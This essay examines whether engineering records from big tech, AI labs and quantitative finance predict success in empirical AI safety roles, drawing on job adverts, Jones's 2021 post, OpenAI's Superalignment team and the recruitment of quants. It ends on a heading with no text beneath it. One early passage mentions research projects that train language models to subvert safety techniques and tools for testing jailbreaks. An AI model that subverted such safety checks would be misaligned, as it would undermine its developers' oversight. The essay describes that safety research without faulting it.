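# Big-Tech, AI-Lab and Quantitative-Finance Experience as Predictors of Success in Empirical AI Safety Work

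## What an engineering record can and cannot show

Empirical AI safety work uses experiments on actual models, chiefly the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to study and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. AI companies, non-profits and university groups employ research engineers to build and run the experiments and the software behind them. These engineers have varying say over what their team studies. Some applicants for these jobs have published safety research, while others have not but have a strong record as engineers at one of the largest technology companies (big tech, or FAANG, for Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google), a large AI lab, or a quantitative trading firm, which trades using mathematical models and whose researchers,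 traders and developers are called quants.

Suppose one such applicant to an alignment team has spent five years at a big-tech company or trading firm, has good reviews and a promotion, and has never written a paper on AI safety. The hiring manager would have little doubt that she can do engineering work, but engineering may be only part of the job, and how large a part depends on what the team does from week to week.

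### A research engineer's week

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes some typical projects in its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. One is to train language models to subvert its safety techniques and see how well they do it. Another is to build tools for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. The advert lists published papers only as a bonus. Its list of what Anthropic looks for starts with "significant" engineering experience, followed by some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, which our applicant may lack.

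Suppose she gets the first of those projects. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a guide for collaborators that the alignment researcher Ethan Perez wrote in the GPT-4 era, describes the daily routine. The engineer starts an experiment in the evening, reads the results in the morning, decides what to run next and writes the code for it in time to start that evening. A run longer than about 16 hours would disrupt this schedule, so she uses a smaller model or cuts the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. Once a week she meets her supervisor for up to an hour to go over the important results and propose next steps.

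That week's work requires two abilities. Execution skill is the ability to turn a chosen question into correct, fast, well-run experiments and working code. Research taste is judgment about which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, and when to drop them. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defined taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. The wider definition used here also covers the small choices that come up every day.

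| Task | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Writing the code for an experiment the team has already agreed on | Execution skill |
| Finding out why a run crashed overnight | Execution skill |
| Cutting a two-day run down to one night | Execution skill, and some taste about what the experiment can do without |
| Deciding whether an odd score is a finding or a bug | Both |
| Choosing tonight's run after reading last night's results | Taste, on a small scale |
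| Giving up on an approach after three weeks | Taste |
| Deciding that the whole question deserves the team's next six months | Taste, and usually a senior colleague's decision |

Perez put rough weights on what makes a strong collaborator: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for driving the direction of the project, 5% for communicating clearly and 5% for everything else. Only half of the 20% is for the high-level choice of what to study. By these weights our applicant looks well placed, especially if she is new to research, because Perez gives execution more weight for junior people whose projects he has scoped. But the 70% also includes choosing good next steps between meetings and predicting which ideas will work, which take research taste as well as engineering skill. The weights also describe one supervisor's highly experimental kind of research, from which he excludes interpretability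 (the study of what goes on inside a model).

How much an engineering record shows depends on the post. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from research contributors, who carry the research out. Contributors need to be very good at programming, while leads program less and need stronger research taste. It adds that this boundary has become blurry at some large labs, and Anthropic does advertise for a "Research Engineer / Scientist" in a single post. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors, interviewed people across the field in late 2025 and found that AI companies also separate safety research from implementation, which means building a safety technique into a product without making the product worse at something else. Implementation calls for senior software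 engineering of the kind people learn over years in industry, so a long engineering record is evidence about most of that job.

AI models have taken over much of the execution. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The same article describes an experiment that separates the two abilities almost completely. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer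 cleanly to production-scale models, but the experiment is still a strong example of how people and AI can divide research work.

Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025, but Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job. In all the models Kwa tried, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, they reported handing over work that was easy to check, dull or low-stakes, and keeping high-level design and decisions that called for "taste". They saw that boundary as moving. Five years of writing code by hand therefore counts for less than it did as proof that someone can produce code. It may still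 count as proof that they can tell good code from bad, which matters more when a model writes most of it.

### Signals, criteria and the several meanings of success

The manager cannot observe the applicant's performance in a job she has not started, and so has to rely on signals. A signal is an observable fact about a candidate, such as a past employer, that helps to estimate something not yet observable. To see whether it is useful, a signal has to be checked against an outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, names absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common criteria. Absenteeism and turnover are easy to count, but an alignment team would learn very little from them.

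Validity is the correlation between a signal and a criterion, from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect prediction). It is easier to picture as the chance of picking the better of two applicants. Suppose a manager compares two applicants drawn at random and always picks the one with the stronger signal. If the signal and criterion jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of picking the better performer is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the validity. The manager is right 50% of the time at a validity of 0, about 60% at 0.3, and about 67% at 0.5, so a signal can be useful even if relying on it leads to the wrong choice a third of the time.

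An employer can measure a test's validity by giving it to current staff and correlating their scores with their performance. ACT (2017), an American testing organisation, calls this a concurrent design. It is quick, but it leaves out everyone the employer turned away, which distorts the correlation (a problem known as range restriction). ACT also advises employers to decide on their goal before choosing a criterion. Deciding on the goal is the harder step in alignment hiring, because "success" can mean at least four things, and the same record may predict one of them well and another not at all.

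Success can mean passing the interviews. Anthropic conducts all its interviews for the alignment post in Python, which many engineers use daily. Someone who once passed a demanding company's coding interviews, and has programmed ever since, will probably pass another set. An engineering record could therefore predict interview success well, but this would be uninteresting because it would mostly show that people who pass one set of coding interviews tend to pass similar ones.

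A good rating from a manager is a better criterion, but it depends on what the manager values. Under Perez's weights, a fast, reliable engineer with few ideas of her own can do very well if someone else supplies the direction. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a 2026 advert for a comparable post, describes people who turn ambiguous research questions into measurable experiments and work without close day-to-day supervision. A manager using those criteria might rate the same engineer much lower.

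A count of useful papers partly measures the taste of whoever assigned the work, although it sounds more objective. A paper's quality depends on the question as well as the work, and the research lead often chooses the question for a contributor. An able engineer who would help produce a strong paper on a well-chosen project may produce nothing worth reading on a poor one.

The remaining question is how to assess the choice of problem itself, for which it is hard to find any criterion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals and estimated how often they agreed on which of two was better. They agreed 53% of the time before discussion, 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence after discussing them in pairs, and 77% in a final set restricted to proposals with clearly different scores. This much disagreement limits how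 strongly any signal can correlate with the researchers' scores. In the standard formula, the correlation an employer observes equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the criterion's reliability (the share of its variation that is not noise). With a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect signal of good judgment would show a correlation of only 0.5. A weak correlation between engineering records and choice of problem could therefore mean that the records carry little information about that choice, or that the judges disagree about which problems are better.

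### Selected or taught

If people from a certain trading firm do well on alignment teams, the firm may have selected able people, or the work may have taught them something they now use. In the first case, the firm's name on a résumé gives the safety team the result of an expensive selection process that it did not have to pay for. Economists have long debated the same question about university degrees.

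The selection and learning explanations imply different ratings for someone who received an offer from the firm and declined it. That person passed the same interviews as the firm's employees but learned nothing on the job. A manager who thinks only selection matters should rate the declined offer as highly as a year or two of employment, while one who thinks only learning matters should give it no weight. Most managers would presumably rate it somewhere in between, and the higher they rate it, the more importance they place on selection.

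When an engineer has stayed at a firm for ten years, by contrast, the hiring decision is evidence about a younger person. Reviews and promotions have added some selection since, but most of what is new in the record is learning, and the manager has to ask what the engineer learned. Someone who spent ten years on one billing system may have learned only what could be learned in two. Some of the lessons may even be unhelpful in safety work. An engineer whose code had to run for years without failing has learned to build carefully, whereas Perez advises a heavy bias towards speed until poor code starts to slow the project down. Length of service therefore doesn't measure how well an engineer fits the work, although such habits can change.

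The adverts draw on both explanations without separating them. OpenAI welcomes a strong record in competitive programming or mathematics contests. Few alignment teams need contest problems solved, so a medal is mainly evidence of general ability. Anthropic mentions Kubernetes clusters (Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines) and complex shared codebases, which people learn to handle by working with them. 80,000 Hours also emphasises learning. It recommends a big-tech company or a promising start-up as the place to become a really good software engineer, and says the leading AI labs are probably the best places to learn machine-learning engineering. This is careers advice, not a measurement. A real test would compare how people who accepted such offers and people who declined them later performed in the same safety jobs.

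If our applicant's past job matters mainly because the company hires selectively, the manager can judge it almost entirely by the company's name. If what she learned there matters more, the name is nearly useless without an account of her work.

### What each kind of record is evidence of

Five years in big tech is direct evidence that an engineer has worked in a large codebase that many people change at once, and often that they have worked on distributed systems, which run across many machines and must keep working when some fail. Alignment teams at the large companies have both. People told MATS that navigating a large production codebase was an essential skill that candidates often lacked. But a big-tech engineer may never have trained a model, and hands-on experience with large models is first among the qualities OpenAI looks for.

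An engineer from an AI lab has usually worked on training runs and experiments with large models. This record is the closest to the daily work of an alignment team, so the manager has to guess least about whether the skills will transfer. The manager still has to find out who came up with the experiments, because keeping a training run going for a month takes considerable skill in execution but doesn't show whether the run was a good idea.

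Quants instead bring experience in statistical research. They look for small effects in noisy data, where most apparent patterns are due to chance and acting on a false one loses money. A safety researcher needs the same caution to decide whether a model's misbehaviour really fell from 8% to 6% or only seemed to. Quant researchers may also choose their own questions and abandon the ones that fail, so their record can show research taste. However, they can often test their choices quickly against market results. Whether a safety problem was worth studying may not be clear for months or years, and Baig and colleagues' figures suggest that people do not always agree on the answer.

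Engineers in these jobs don't routinely have to decide which alignment problem matters. Their priorities come from a product plan in big tech, the next model at an AI lab, and profit in quantitative finance. Engineers on a lab's own safety team are an exception, but they already have the experience that our applicant lacks. Five years of good reviews therefore don't show whether she has good judgment about alignment research.

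## Anthropic's and OpenAI's appeals to engineers and machine-learning experts

Two AI companies have nevertheless appealed publicly for people with records like hers. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Anthropic engineer Andy Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was holding back the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Less than two years later, OpenAI invited machine-learning experts to move into alignment even if they had never worked on it. Both appeals depend on a view of what safety work involves, and neither company published figures on how such hires performed.

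### Why experiments created a demand for engineers

The argument starts with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. Jones allowed that such a model might not be dangerous, but thought it plausible that it already had some of the problems of future, dangerous systems, and that solving them there would help later. Before GPT-3, people in AI safety could only predict what might go wrong, but now they could run experiments. These experiments need a lot of custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code per project. Few people in the field had invested in software engineering skills before about mid-2020, so safety organisations had trouble recruiting for them.

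Each step of the argument is plausible for 2021, but the conclusion is only that the field lacked something it needed. A team with more good ideas than it can test will gain a lot from another strong engineer, whatever her research taste, so the argument is no reason to expect her to choose experiments well. It also gets weaker as code becomes easier to produce, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

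Jones also claimed that research and engineering were no longer separate jobs. Previously, researchers built rough prototypes and engineers cleaned them up. With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering. As evidence, Jones said that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. At Anthropic, some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves (plots of how a model improves during training) and trying variations in model design, while one of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire who had most excited Jones's colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

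Studying learning curves for weeks takes some research taste, so the anecdotes count against a strict division of labour. But they are hand-picked, and Jones didn't say who decided those variations were worth trying. The excitement about the cluster builder is evidence of what Anthropic's staff hoped to get from a new colleague, but not of how that colleague's work turned out.

Jones said that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining and was easy to get on with, and treated both qualities as hard requirements. Many of the engineers also had experience with distributed or numerical systems, read current machine-learning papers comfortably, had thought a lot about AI safety, or knew a scarce speciality such as security or social science. These traits were optional, and several people had only one or none of them. When a developer with almost no machine-learning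 background asked how far they were from the required standard, Jones estimated a few months of full-time study for someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability.

Another reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, since most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. (Effective altruism is a movement that has supplied many of AI safety's recruits.) Jones answered that many of them didn't know about the need, that they tended to lack numerical and distributed-systems experience, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers". The shortage was therefore of top engineers. Five years at a well-known company make it more likely that our applicant is one, but big-tech companies employ too many engineers for most of them to be at that level.

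### Jones's litmus test

Jones wrote that readers should apply if they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks. They would submit the work as a substantial pull request, a proposed change to shared code that its maintainers review before accepting. This was close to what people at Anthropic did all day, and an engineer who could get a change into PyTorch could probably get one into Anthropic's own code.

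This test follows the reasoning of a work-sample test, in which the candidate does part of the job. But the reader only imagines doing the work, so people who misjudge their own ability will get the wrong answer. If the test measures anything, it measures execution skill. One commenter asked whether it also covered thinking of a useful contribution to a library, which requires knowing the library's shortcomings. Noticing a feature that other users would want takes some research taste, while fixing a bug from a public list takes almost none. The commenter proposed that safety engineers publish one or two difficult toy problems, which would have made the test easier to take and removed the need to choose what to work on. Anthropic later set roughly this kind of practical test for its performance engineers, who make programs run faster.

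The pull request was half of the test that Jones gave to people in person. For the other half, they were told "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future" and had to give a nuanced, well-thought-out response. This is a crude test of judgment. An engineer who has thought about which dangers are serious has begun to decide what is worth studying, and one who has never considered the matter will probably reveal it within minutes. But a good answer doesn't show that the engineer would abandon a failing approach after three weeks. The result also depends on one listener's idea of nuance, and Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers in the field often disagree about which of two proposals is better.

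Another reader objected that "great" was vague, and that an engineer could be great in ways unrelated to machine-learning libraries. Jones replied that the breadth was deliberate. Several engineers in AI safety had tried hard to define great software engineering and had found themselves "missing the forest for the trees", so a test that pointed at tacit skill seemed better than a list. That defence is reasonable if experienced engineers, judging separately, tend to pick the same people. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that they do, and if they don't, the test may do little more than select people who resemble existing engineers.

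A sharper criticism was that the question about the future would reward fluent talkers. The critic argued that recruitment is adversarial, because rival technology companies with better hiring systems reject people who speak well but can't code, and those people then turn up at the safety labs. Applicants would also rehearse their answers now that the question was public. Jones replied that the test was only meant for engineers to apply to themselves, and declined to discuss Anthropic's real interviews, partly for the reasons the critic had given. This reply is a little at odds with the post, in which Jones puts the question to people face to face. The criticism is weaker if applicants must pass both halves of the test, because a fluent speaker who can't code will fail the coding half. It has more force when many applicants pass the coding half and the conversation decides between them.

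The third objection was a question about why Anthropic needed engineers who were "aligned", in the sense of sharing its mission, when it could probably attract talented people who weren't. Nobody in the discussion answered it. One possible answer follows from Jones's description of the work. If engineers choose some of their own experiments, a manager can't check every choice, and someone who cares about the risks may make better choices unsupervised. That motive would matter less for an engineer who only carries out agreed plans.

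Anthropic acts as though commitment matters. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that all candidates now have a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Interviewers asked one candidate how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. They also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. Two former employees told Mills that the share-price question was not always part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025.

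The old worry about rehearsed answers looks better founded now. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites, and the founder of one coaching company pointed out that this is a small price for a salary $200,000 higher. Much of that coaching is presumably technical. But one person on Blind admitted in an interview that they would not be happy if their stock were worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If that impression was right, the question can penalise honest candidates and favour those who have learned what to say. The question is also about motive, and someone willing to give up the money can still have poor judgment about experiments.

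### Getting an interview in the first place

A later online discussion about self-taught machine-learning engineers quoted Jones's advice, and one participant remarked that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a reputation for caring about credentials. A DeepMind employee disagreed, writing that its interviews evaluated skills and that it would happily hire a self-taught research engineer, though probably not a self-taught research scientist. But DeepMind had too many applicants to interview them all, the employee added, so it might reject some self-taught engineers before they could show their skills. A recommendation from a member of staff could secure an interview, after which success would depend mainly on skill.

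A former employer's name can therefore matter a great deal when a lab decides whom to interview and hardly at all afterwards, which makes the lab's own records easy to misread. If a lab interviews big-tech engineers because of their employer's name, but interviews people from unknown companies only if they have impressive public work, the second group will be unusually strong and may well pass the interviews as often as the first. Here too, range restriction would lead a manager who looked only at interview results to conclude that big-tech experience predicts nothing, even if it would have been a useful signal among all applicants.

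The DeepMind employee also gave an example of what can replace a famous name. While assessing internship applicants for CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, this person read a blog post by one of them, Matthew Rahtz. The post was easily enough to earn an interview and nearly enough for an offer. Engineers have a harder time producing public work like this if their employers keep code secret, as is normal at the trading firms from which AI companies have also recruited. These engineers may have to write something in their spare time, or rely on the firm's name and a recommendation.

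In the same discussion, several participants thought that DeepMind gave research engineers less freedom than OpenAI did, and one knew of engineers there who had found it difficult to lead projects. The DeepMind employee could name two research engineers who were leading safety projects at the time, and said that people with PhDs tended to lead because their experience usually made them better at it. Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement, but it matters when judging an engineer's record, because an engineer whose employer never let her choose a project will have no successful choices to show, even if she has good taste.

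### OpenAI's invitation to machine-learning experts

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) went further than Jones's post. It announced a new team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to solve within four years the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. It said it was optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

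Leike explained the hiring policy in an interview with 80,000 Hours the same summer. Most of the people the team hoped to hire had not worked on alignment, because so few people had. He said machine-learning skill was the core expertise, and that newcomers could learn what they needed about alignment on the job and might bring a fresh perspective. He did not require a PhD, even for research scientists. He described two kinds of promising candidates for research engineer roles: people from scientific or technical fields who take six months to reimplement machine-learning papers, and machine-learning engineers at technology companies who want to change subject.

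The second background fits some big-tech engineers very well, but our applicant would qualify only if her five years had involved machine learning. Jones, unlike Leike, would take a great software engineer who still had to learn machine learning, because Anthropic had large systems to build. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the Superalignment team would mostly use infrastructure that other people at OpenAI had built, so its members had to be able to debug large distributed systems but not create them. Much of his case also concerned the supply of candidates. His team had about 20 people and expected to hire at least ten more by the end of the year, so it couldn't insist on alignment experience that hardly anyone had, even if that experience is the best predictor of success.

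In Leike's account, the "machine learning problem" involves more than ordinary machine-learning research. He told Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that alignment tasks fall into two groups. The first resembles ordinary machine-learning research and consists of implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second includes working out which experiments would improve people's ability to supervise advanced AI, and what to do next when a paper is finished. Leike thought there was a lot in the second group, despite alignment's similarity to machine learning, because the problem was still "vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

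These two groups correspond closely to execution skill and research taste. A successful machine-learning career is strong evidence of execution skill. It is evidence of research taste only if judgment acquired while making models more capable carries over to making them safe, which OpenAI assumed without argument. Leike expected people towards the scientist end of the team to do more of the work of choosing experiments and those towards the engineer end to do more of the building, with most people moving between the two. The interviews he outlined to 80,000 Hours leaned towards execution. They began with a technical screening and an introductory chat, followed by two to four interviews on coding or machine learning and one on cultural fit. An interviewer could ask about the choice of experiments in any of these, but Leike mentioned no stage devoted to it. He said the bigger filter was whether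 applicants really cared about the problem and were very good at coding and machine learning.

The team lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI was integrating the team's work into its other research. It also reported that Sutskever and Leike had both left that week, and that Leike had sharply criticized the company as he left. Fortune (2024) connected the departures with a longer dispute over safety that had surfaced in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

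The team's breakup doesn't show that the hiring policy failed, because a company can break up a team whose members are doing excellent work, and neither report blamed the newcomers. The team's published research wouldn't show whether the policy worked either, because OpenAI had started the team with people from its previous alignment team and other parts of the company. Testing the policy would require comparing the newcomers' work with that of colleagues who had alignment experience.

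### What Anthropic asks for in 2026

Anthropic still recruits along the lines that Jones described. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience and about half have PhDs. Engineers have co-authored all its papers, often as first author. The page advises people with engineering backgrounds to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews, and promises them as much influence over the company's direction as anyone else. Jones gave the same advice in 2021, after seeing engineers apply for research posts and underperform on measures that didn't suit them. Anthropic also tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. A merged pull request would let a recruiter check whether an applicant passes Jones's imaginary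 test.

Besides general engineering ability, Anthropic's alignment team wants research experience and knowledge of safety, which are among the main criteria in its listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (30 June 2026). Jones had treated an interest in safety as optional.

| Quality | Jones on Anthropic's engineers, 2021 | Anthropic on its alignment post, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Must be "great" | "Significant" software, machine-learning or research engineering experience |
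| AI research | Reading current papers comfortably is a plus | Some experience of contributing to empirical projects |
| AI safety | Caring and thinking about it is a plus | Some familiarity with technical safety research, and care about AI's impacts |
| Working with others | Must be easy to get on with | Prefers collaborative projects and picks up slack |
| Large systems | Distributed or numerical experience is a plus | Kubernetes and complex shared codebases are a plus |
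| Published papers | Not mentioned | A plus |
| Formal credentials | Not mentioned | Not needed, though the listing gives a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience as the minimum |

The two differ partly because Jones was writing about engineers across the whole company, while the listing is for a single team. None of the criteria is absolute, and Anthropic encourages people to apply without meeting every qualification. Even so, our applicant would be weaker on two of the main criteria than on the first. She could improve her position by spending a few months running experiments on open models and publishing what she found, which would count as AI research experience and give the interviewers something to ask her about. Competition is probably stiff, since Anthropic has raised the salary range from $315,000–$340,000 in an earlier version of the listing to $350,000–$500,000.

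In autumn 2026 Anthropic used a new programme, the Anthropic Residency, to appeal to professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank well above the ordinary senior grade). It offers them a paid placement of six weeks to six months with a mentor, and they don't need to know machine learning. Jones had wanted engineers because experiments needed so much software, but the Residency is based on the view that as models improve, AI research depends more on the ability to set its direction and "judge what is worth doing". Anthropic believes senior people in quantitative fields often have this ability already.

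That is a much bolder claim about what a record predicts, because it assumes that people can bring research taste from another field. Some of them may be able to. A staff engineer has usually had to decide which projects a large group should take on, which our applicant probably has not done. But the engineer made those decisions with good knowledge of her own systems, and nobody yet knows how much of that judgment would carry over to a new subject. The placements could provide evidence, but residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so mentors may learn more about how residents pursue a question than about how they would choose one.

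### What "about half" leaves out

The statement that about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine-learning experience is useful to hesitant engineers because it shows that they can be hired without it. But it doesn't show that the experience makes little difference to an applicant's chances. If 900 applicants had no machine-learning experience and 100 did, and the company hired ten from each group, half of its new staff would have no such experience, yet applicants who had it would have been nine times as likely to be hired. If the numbers of applicants were reversed, the same hires would mean that the experience had counted against people. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without figures for the applicants Anthropic rejected.

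Hiring rates would in any case only show who passes the interviews. Performance is harder to study because people hired without machine-learning experience presumably had a compensating strength, such as exceptional skill with distributed systems. If both groups later earned equal ratings, that might mean only that the interviewers had weighed the applicants' different strengths correctly. Machine-learning experience could still make one of two otherwise similar applicants better at the job. The figure also covers all technical staff, only some of whom are alignment researchers.

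Jones's remark that every engineer at Anthropic had been great before joining has a different problem. When everyone on the staff meets a requirement, there is nobody to compare them with, so its correlation with performance can't be calculated. Great engineers may have been essential, or slightly less great ones might have done just as well. To find out, an employer would need to hire some people from just below its usual standard, record every applicant's score, and have managers who don't know the scores rate the new staff a year later. It would also need separate ratings for carrying out experiments and for choosing them. Anthropic lets unsuccessful candidates reapply after 12 months, so it may employ some people it once rejected. It could learn a little from their performance about what its first decision missed, though most of them will have had another year to improve before being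 hired.

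## AI companies' recruitment of quants

In June 2025, about 150 quant researchers met Anthropic employees at a rooftop bar in Manhattan, where former hedge-fund quants urged them to apply to the company (Bloomberg Law, *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups*, 2025). The full Bloomberg story, republished by Advisor Perspectives, adds that Anthropic was about to hold a similar event in London, and that OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity were also trying to recruit quants. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it wanted quants for "the rigorous analytical thinking and empirical research methods" they have, and that these skills overlap substantially with the technical challenges of making AI systems safer and more capable.

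If Anthropic is right, five years at a trading firm should help our applicant on an alignment team. But its statement covered work on capable systems as well as safe ones, and AI companies had other reasons to want quants. Quants know how to cut delays in software, and chatbot users want quick answers. Anthropic and Perplexity were also selling more to financial companies. Quants were also easy to hire, because the agreements that stop many of them from joining a rival trading firm don't cover AI companies. Mike Doonan, a technology recruiter, estimated that requests from AI and software companies for people with quant backgrounds had risen by 40–50% in 12 to 18 months. Any of these reasons could explain that rise.

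Agustin Lebron, a former trader at the trading firm Jane Street, told Bloomberg that the pitch to quants was "come and build the machine god", but suspected that many of them would end up working out how to get people to buy things from ads. Lebron now works at a trading start-up and so may have an interest in keeping quants in finance. Still, if most of the quants at a lab work on products or speed, a safety team would learn little from even excellent reviews of their work about how quants do in alignment.

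A quant's move to an AI lab used to be stronger evidence of motive because it meant a pay cut. Aron Thomas and Charles Guo left Jane Street for Anthropic in 2025, and Guo explained that AI was going to change a great deal and that it seemed important to be involved. A quant who gave up half her income for that reason would have given evidence that she meant it. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher and former quant, has pointed out that recruits no longer need to take a pay cut. A manager at a large lab can therefore infer less from the move than before, though someone joining a small non-profit may still give up income.

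### Moves in both directions

By autumn 2026, AI companies and quant firms were competing hard for the same people. McMurray (2026), in *$24bn AI lab co-founded by an ex-Jane Street intern*, estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 5–10% of technical staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic had come from finance. OpenAI had hosted dinners for high-frequency traders with a few years' experience and offered them up to $3 million. Mistral, the French lab in the title, had hired only a handful of people from the major quant firms, and nearly all of them had only been interns at those firms. McMurray suggested that this was because Paris has few trading firms to hire from, and because many quants have only a bachelor's degree and might need extra scientific training. Neither explanation implies that former quants do badly at Mistral.

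Trading firms have responded with money and academic freedom. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, an October summary of a Bloomberg report, new machine-learning PhDs can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year, and a few get $800,000. Several firms are funding doctoral students or opening AI laboratories. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers have left the hedge fund Two Sigma for Anthropic. In the other direction, former DeepMind scientists have gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. In November, McMurray (2026) reported in *Anthropic hired Goldman Sachs' ex-chief security architect from Google* that Nataniel Ruiz had also left DeepMind, for a quant research team at Citadel.

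These departures don't clearly fit Lebron's prediction that disappointed quants would return to finance. Ruiz is a computer scientist who had worked on generating images and video, and McMurray mentions no earlier job in finance. Anthony Forte, the subject of Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI*, fits a little better, since he had spent about 17 years at a research organisation associated with a hedge fund before his two years at OpenAI, but he is a mechanical engineer. The security architect whom Anthropic hired had worked at Goldman Sachs for 12 years and would presumably count as "ex-finance" on LinkedIn, though he wasn't a quant either. Headcounts like McMurray's therefore combine people whose work histories are evidence of quite different skills.

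These reports cover dinners, offers, departures and headcounts, but none of them covers how quants perform in safety roles. Companies may keep hiring quants because earlier hires did well, or because their rivals are hiring them. Without performance data, the best a manager can do is look at what quant research involves and judge how much of it an alignment team could use.

### What quant research teaches

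The main difficulty in a quant's work is noise, according to In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at Jane Street. On the firm's podcast (*Finding Signal in the Noise*, 2025), Cho repeated a colleague's comparison with training a language model, in which the quant has a hundred times as much data, but 99% of it is garbage and nobody knows which parts. Even a good model explains only a small part of how prices move.

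The few patterns in market data don't last, because traders who spot one trade on it, and their trading removes it. According to *Morning Coffee*, a column about finance jobs, Alex Davies of Jump Trading contrasted this with translation, where competitors don't start changing the language when a language model produces a perfect translation. Markets can also change suddenly for everyone at once. Cho remarked that a financial crisis seems to come along about once a year, after which the data may look different, whereas recognising handwritten digits has been the same task for decades.

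The patterns that safety researchers study are less stable than those in handwritten digits but more stable than those in markets. Companies replace their models every few months, and when they block one jailbreak, people look for another. Someone who has seen profitable trading patterns disappear should be less surprised when a safety technique works on one model and fails on the next, and more inclined to check that it still works before relying on it.

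Much of a quant's job is checking for errors, which is good preparation for checking an alignment team's results. For example, a quant who studies American shares since 2005 using a list of companies that trade today will leave out every company that failed or was taken over, so her results will look too good. Cho recommends building a small dataset by hand first, to learn what kinds of error to expect. Ron Minsky, who hosts the podcast, added that if other people have altered the data or code since the last run, a researcher who thinks she made one change may be testing six. The columnist Davies noted that a surprising amount of the work has always been checking datasets for bank holidays.

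A quant's job title is weak evidence of which of these things she has done. Cho joined Jane Street as a "quantitative trader", and in her first year learned the firm's programming language, wrote tools for her desk and took calls from brokers. Traders at Jane Street do research, software engineering and live trading in varying proportions. Some of the firm's researchers now train large neural networks on thousands of high-end graphics chips, so their experience is close to an AI-lab engineer's. Others fit simple regressions to small datasets. Cho said that it makes sense to prioritize flexible tools over robust ones when an idea is unlikely to succeed. Perez gives alignment researchers roughly the same advice, so a quant who has worked this way may have few habits to change.

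Trading firms are also highly selective. Citadel had 108,000 applicants for its summer 2025 internships, according to Advisor Perspectives' copy of the Bloomberg story. Cho was hired straight from university after an exhausting day of interviews. She had a background in competition mathematics and knew nothing about finance. Some quants were accomplished scientists before they entered finance. McMurray reported in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research* that Jeremy Mardon had left G-Research after a decade for BeyondMath, a small AI lab that trains models on the laws of physics. Before joining G-Research, he had completed a PhD and five years of postdoctoral work in theoretical physics. If he does well at BeyondMath, it will be hard to tell how much his ten years in finance contributed.

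### Two hundred worthless signals

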